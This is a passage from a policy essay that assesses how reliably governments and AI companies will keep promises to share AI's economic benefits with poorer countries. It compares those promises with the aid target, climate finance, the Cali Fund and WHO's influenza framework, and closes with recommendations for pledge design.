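By early 2025, as Dennis and colleagues noted, journalists were reporting that OpenAI planned to drop this model to attract investors. It did so in October 2025, when, according to its announcement, the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake of about 26 percent, which OpenAI then valued at about $130 billion. The foundation also received the right to more shares if the company's value rose steeply, and it announced plans to spend $25 billion on health and protection against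 AI risks.

Whether the non-profit gained or lost depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose the investors' caps totaled $1 trillion. Under the old structure, the non-profit would receive nothing from the first $1 trillion of returns and everything after that. With a 26 percent stake, it receives 26 cents of every dollar from the start. Both arrangements pay about $350 billion when total returns reach $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, the non-profit would receive $4 trillion under the old structure and $1.3 trillion from the stake.

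This ignores the foundation's right to extra shares and any later dilution of its stake. Still, the change clearly leaves the non-profit better off if OpenAI is moderately successful, and much worse off in the extreme case the cap was meant for.

OpenAI's profit cap was more binding than the aid target because it was part of the company's legal structure, but OpenAI and its investors could renegotiate that structure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, obtained concessions and let the restructuring go ahead. People abroad who might have benefited from the cap had no standing in those talks.

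### The UN's Global Fund for AI

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out a plan for a Global Fund for AI in *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity, most of which have no national AI strategy, little computing power and few trained people. Guterres estimated that $1–3 billion could move a group of them up to the next level of capacity in two to four years. Even $3 billion is about 1 percent of the amount by which donors missed the 0.7 percent aid target in 2025.

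All contributions to the fund would be voluntary. A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other parties, including representatives of recipients, would guide the fund's spending but could not make anyone contribute. One suggestion is that large technology platforms donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate, or $30 trillion at the lower rate.

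Guterres cites a charge on airline tickets as a precedent. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is, because France and several other governments made that charge a compulsory tax on passengers.

The vaccine bond, in the same document, is a better model. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasurer, sells bonds backed by those pledges, and the proceeds go immediately to Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poorer countries. The donors' later payments repay the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. It shows that governments can bind themselves to give aid when they choose to, which weakens the third premise of Dennis and colleagues' argument. Guterres lists similar "AI development bonds" as an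 option.

He has since pressed for the top of his range. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he named a target of $3 billion, less than 1 percent of one technology company's annual revenue, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In July, a year after he published the plan, he told a conference in Shanghai that he would soon present recommendations for the fund and asked governments to support it (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)).

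### A dividend for every person

Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing AI wealth, proposes paying individuals directly. A global fund would hold wealth created by AI and make regular payments, first to people in the poorest communities and eventually to everyone. She argues that people are owed a share because AI companies build on public data and on knowledge accumulated over centuries.

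She does not set an amount. For scale, the $488 billion in the Windfall Clause example would come to about $49 a year for each of 10 billion people, or almost $700 each if it were divided among only the nearly 700 million people who now live in extreme poverty.

Yelizarova considers several ways to fill the fund. Governments could tax AI-driven gains and pass on part of the revenue. AI developers could require companies that replace many workers to pay into the fund as a condition of using their models, though she thinks this arrangement could break down once it became inconvenient. Or the fund could own shares in AI companies, which would give it a legal claim harder to evade than a pledge to share profits. But somebody has to pay for the shares or persuade companies to give them up. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that buying large voting stakes would be extremely expensive, and that company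 boards often block buyers who try to acquire more than 10 to 15 percent.

The existing dividends that Yelizarova cites show that the security of the payments depends on their legal form. Alaska usually pays each resident between $1,000 and $2,000 a year from oil revenue, but the state can cut or suspend the payments when its budget is tight. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects their entitlement. In both cases, one government controls the money and answers to the people who receive it. A global dividend would have no such government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, avoided that problem in a 2021 proposal limited to the United States, under which large companies would give shares to a public fund that paid citizens.

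In September 2026 President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea proposed a similar idea, a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", to the UN General Assembly. Its aim is for people to benefit from AI through healthcare, social security, work, housing and culture, according to a summary by Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Their summary does not specify how much money would be provided or who would pay.

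### Promises already on record

The leading companies have made broad promises about sharing AI's benefits. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's stated mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither statement includes a percentage or a date, whereas the 0.7 percent target lets anyone calculate how far a donor has fallen short.

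Some governments have announced large sums without saying where the money will come from. In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund for the continent. In a report that July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that many such plans were still preliminary and that several had no clear source of funding.

The firmer pledges are much smaller and come from aid budgets and charity. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners committed about $100 million to AI for development in Africa. In September 2026 the foundation pledged a further $1 billion to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality* (2026). That is a third of what Guterres wants for the UN fund, and the pledge doesn't depend on any AI company making a profit.

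## How far the aid record predicts what AI pledges will deliver

The 0.7 percent record is a good guide to AI promises that resemble the aid target, where a government or company says it will try, nobody can force it to pay, and someone has to find the money again every year. It is a weaker guide to signed contracts, sharing that serves the giver, or benefits that cost little to share.

### A contract can bind a company

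Poor countries cannot sue donors for missing the 0.7 percent aid target, because the General Assembly resolution that set it is a recommendation and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A court can, however, order a company to honour a contract and let creditors seize its assets if it refuses.

Usually only the parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, so the people the Windfall Clause is meant to help probably could not. American law lets outsiders enforce a contract intended to benefit them, but a judge is unlikely to accept "humanity" as identifying particular beneficiaries. The parties can also usually change the terms until the outsider has relied on the promise, accepted it or sued. A company and a friendly charity could therefore agree on a smaller payment, and perhaps only a state attorney general could object.

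Donors could ignore the 0.7 percent target, but a company that wants to get out of a contract needs the consent of someone who can ask for something in return. OpenAI's non-profit, for example, got shares when the profit cap ended. A contract is therefore more useful than a best-efforts promise, even if it doesn't survive. A mission statement offers no such protection, so the comparison with aid seems fair there.

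### Sharing could get cheaper and stay unpopular

Donor countries became much richer after 1961, but the share of their income they gave as aid fell by about half. So even if AI makes rich countries much richer and 0.7 percent of their income easier to spare, they may not give a larger share.

The amount of money still grew. Donors gave 0.54 percent of about $1.03 trillion in 1961, or $5.6 billion. American consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since then, so that is about $60 billion in 2025 dollars. Donors gave nearly three times as much in 2025, $174.3 billion, though the DAC also has more members now.

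Suppose AI doubles donors' combined GNI from $67 trillion to $134 trillion, after inflation.

- If they keep giving 0.26 percent, aid doubles to about $348 billion.
- If their share halves again, aid stays at about $174 billion.
- To give $469 billion, which is 0.7 percent of today's GNI, they would need to give 0.35 percent.

If donors' incomes rose substantially, poor countries could receive much more money even if donors gave the same share of their income as before. Poor countries would gain nothing if that share fell as fast as incomes rose.

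AI could also put donor governments under more pressure to spend money at home. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation may shift income from workers to the owners of AI systems, and that workers who can't find new jobs could end up worse off. In donor countries, those workers can vote for more domestic spending. The same automation could hurt poorer countries by eroding their advantage in labour-intensive industries, so the need for aid might grow at the same time as domestic demands on the budget. AI companies don't face voters, but a developer that expects to spend all its cash on the next model may decide it has nothing to spare, however high its revenue.

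### Sharing in exchange for something

Aid to Ukraine showed how readily donors pay when their own security is at stake. Frontier AI states may have similar reasons to share AI. They want other countries to adopt common safety rules, because an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon could do damage across borders. But each country would prefer to leave the burden of following the rules to others. Dennis and colleagues suggest giving access to AI's benefits only to countries that adopt the rules. They cite as a precedent Atoms for Peace, a 1950s American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger of weapons.

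A promise to share benefits could also persuade a country to stay out of a race to build the most advanced AI. Suppose a country has a 30 percent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs it 20. Racing is worth 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 on average. If the leader promises it 15 to stay out, the country should accept only if it thinks the chance of being paid is above two thirds. If it thinks the chance is only one half, the leader has to offer more than 20. The aid record encourages such distrust, which would make these deals more expensive and perhaps impossible.

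What the leader shares also matters. In some of the models that Dennis and colleagues cite, sharing AI technology could narrow the gap between leader and follower and lead the follower to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

Promises based on self-interest are easier to believe, since the giver loses something by breaking them, but self-interest also determines who receives anything. A country has something to trade if it makes chipmaking equipment, has a huge market or could plausibly build dangerous AI itself. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) points to India, then OpenAI's second-largest market, as a country that might demand better terms. A small, poor country with few paying users could offer its diplomatic support, which may be worth something while the United States and China compete for influence, but probably not much. The American partnership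 on AI for developing countries, launched in 2024, came with $100 million.

Poorer countries sometimes hold something that richer ones need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty, as a deal in which countries of the global South receive benefits in exchange for genetic resources. Wiaterek and Snoeij, however, write that countries which share these resources usually fail to get the benefits of the research, such as pandemic-related products.

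A bargain also lasts only as long as both sides need it. A state that pulled far ahead in AI might no longer care whether others cooperated. Recipients could by then depend on its systems for public services, and Dennis and colleagues warn that the provider could threaten to cut them off. Losing the software it runs on could disrupt a health service more than the budget gap left by an unreliable donor.

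### Access in place of money

AI companies already sell their systems around the world, so sharing may not need a pledge. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously, noting that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded one family of open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using leading models was falling quickly.

Those models remained expensive for some people even as prices fell. In early 2025, processing a million tokens (fragments of words) of input and a million of output with a leading model cost about $18. That was about 9 percent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 percent in Ethiopia. In the poorest countries, a year's subscription at $20 a month cost at least 20 percent of average annual income. Prices for a given level of ability have kept falling, but two billion people have no internet access and so cannot use even the cheaper models.

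Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that sharing technology has advantages over sending money, especially as aid, which comes with conditions and distortions. Their main example is the telephone, which helped people in low-income countries earn a living, get information and deal with emergencies. Since large transfers from rich to poor are "not happening", they also think more of the responsibility falls on the people who control technology. This is an argument about what technologists owe, and it gives little reason to expect them to provide it. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would bear this responsibility.

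One of their historical examples suggests that shared technology is more secure than aid when sharing it takes only one decision. In 1959 a Volvo engineer, Nils Bohlin, invented the three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other carmakers use the patent for free. Volvo did not have to fund the scheme every year, and other companies could keep copying the design whatever Volvo's next managers thought of it.

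An AI model that anyone can download is similar, because users keep their copies. Access through a company's own servers is more like aid, because every use costs the company money and the company or its government can withdraw the service. Downloadable models give users the most secure access, but they are also the riskiest form of sharing, since nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a proposal published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as one of its three pillars. Governments that take non-proliferation seriously will want to keep the most capable models on servers they can control.

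The other two pillars are technology transfer, including training, and the redistribution of economic gains, so Adan and colleagues treat access as an addition to money. Katya Klinova, who leads work on AI for development at the UN's innovation lab, explains in an essay for the Windfall Trust why access alone may disappoint. Cheap smartphones are now common even in villages where houses still have dirt floors and no sanitation. She adds that an AI system able to discover drugs might never be used on diseases of the poor, for the same commercial reasons that pharmaceutical companies neglect those diseases now. Cash would at least let recipients decide what they need most.

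The aid record predicts little about whether ordinary AI services will spread, because companies have their own reasons to sell them. It is more relevant to what the market leaves out, such as electricity, internet connections and tools for people who can't pay, which somebody has to fund year after year.

### Other promises to share

The aid target is a single case, so it is weak evidence of how often governments and companies keep promises of this kind. Three other cases cover both groups.

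In 2009 developed countries pledged to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries deal with climate change. The pledge had a sum and a date, but governments never agreed how much each of them would contribute. The OECD counted $83.3 billion for 2020, $89.6 billion for 2021 and $115.9 billion for 2022, so donors reached the goal two years late. The totals overstate the achievement because most of the public money was loans, which the OECD counted at face value, and donors could report much of the same money as aid.

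Developed countries did worse on a newer goal for nature, missing their promise of at least $20 billion a year by 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). At the UN biodiversity conference in Yerevan in October 2026, governments argued about whether emerging economies should pay too. They agreed to let willing countries "signal interest" in confidential talks. An AI fund would probably face the same argument over whether China should pay.

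The Cali Fund is the closest parallel to a voluntary levy on AI companies. Set up under the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), a UN treaty, it asks companies to pay for using genetic data from plants, animals and microbes. Under the CBD Secretariat's *Guide for Parties*, large companies in sectors such as drugs, cosmetics and biotechnology should pay 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue, whichever they prefer. A company counts as large if it meets two of three tests, averaged over three years: assets of $20 million, annual sales of $50 million, and annual profit of $5 million. Some AI services that use genetic data are also covered.

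A drug company with $10 billion of revenue and $2 billion of profit could choose between paying the UN biodiversity fund $20 million and $10 million. The fund's designers thought it might raise $1 billion a year. By October 2026, twenty months after it opened, it had collected $7,085 from three companies (The Straits Times, *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, 2026). Two more had pledged $3,571.

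The genetic data is in free public databases, so companies can use it without paying. A company that pays gets a certificate exempting it from further payments under the scheme for that year's use, but businesses worry that national governments won't recognise the certificate and will charge them again. They also see that their competitors aren't paying. Governments could fix part of this with national laws to encourage contributions, but no country had passed or was even discussing one, according to a campaigner quoted by The Straits Times.

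Industry has also resisted the terms. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) reports that an international drug industry federation called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation told reporters that the scheme overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies use the data. Non-governmental groups, by contrast, complain that the fund's founding agreement treats payments as donations and not as a way of meeting an obligation, as Third World Network reported.

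The CBD's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, a draft decision for the Yerevan conference, left the rates unchanged and called for more work on the certificates. The draft would let the fund make early payouts once it held $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had collected.

In 2007 Indonesia withheld samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus, complaining that companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In response, the World Health Organization's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Countries send flu viruses to a network of laboratories, and the manufacturers that use the network are asked to cover half its running costs, a share set at about $28 million a year. They had paid more than $200 million by 2023.

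WHO also signs binding contracts with manufacturers for supplies in a pandemic. A vaccine maker might agree to donate or reserve about 10 percent of its output. These promises are more valuable and harder to keep, because they fall due when every government wants the same vaccines.

| Promise | What binds the payers | What payers get | What they paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate finance: $100 billion a year by 2020 | A political pledge | Goodwill in climate talks | $83.3 billion in 2020, $115.9 billion in 2022 |
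| Cali Fund: 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue | Nothing; the rates are indicative | A certificate of uncertain value | $7,085 by October 2026 |
| Influenza framework: about $28 million a year | WHO rules, with contracts for pandemic supplies | Use of a network that supplies virus samples | More than $200 million by 2023 |

These cases are not enough to estimate a success rate. Of the five promises, counting the aid target and the nature goal, only the influenza payments came roughly on schedule. Even if the five were a random sample, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from below 1 percent to about 72 percent. But they are well-known UN schemes, not a random sample, and many of the same governments back them.

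Comparing the two corporate schemes is more useful. Both ask companies to pay for biological material or data from around the world. The manufacturers that paid depend on the laboratory network, while users of genetic data can get it without paying. Other differences could also explain the gap in payments, such as WHO requesting a much smaller sum from fewer companies. Still, it would be unwise to expect large voluntary payments from AI companies that get nothing in return.

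### Which designs the evidence favours

A payment formula with deadlines makes it easy to see when a pledge has been missed, but the Cali Fund shows that it doesn't bring in money by itself. It helps more if it divides a total among named payers. The climate goal didn't do this, so every government could blame the others for the shortfall. An AI pledge should therefore specify who owes how much in which year, and what happens if a company reports no profit.

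**Payment in advance** avoids a fresh decision every year. None of the three cases tested it with money. Klinova worries that redistribution depends on powerful actors being willing to keep sharing, and transferring company shares in advance reduces that dependence. Dennis and colleagues add that a fund holding shares across the AI supply chain would gain value as the companies succeeded, and so perhaps as they caused more disruption. The shares could also become worthless.

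Whoever enforces the pledge needs more than a right to complain. Britain's aid law gave Parliament a yearly explanation of any shortfall but no money. WHO can sue companies that break their supply contracts with it, and companies have a reason to stay on good terms with the network it coordinates. For AI, the enforcer might be a fund with a contract and enough money for lawyers, or a government that makes payment a condition of selling in its market. The enforcer should not depend on the company for its income, and any change to the terms should need the consent of people who represent the recipients.

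Independent counting matters most when companies give access instead of cash. Suppose a company gives a million people free subscriptions with a list price of $240 a year. It could announce a $240 million gift even if serving them costs $40 each, or $40 million in total. The value to people who would never have paid $240 is hard to know. The same problem arose when the OECD counted climate loans at face value. An outside body should set the method before the first payment and report cash, services and shares separately.
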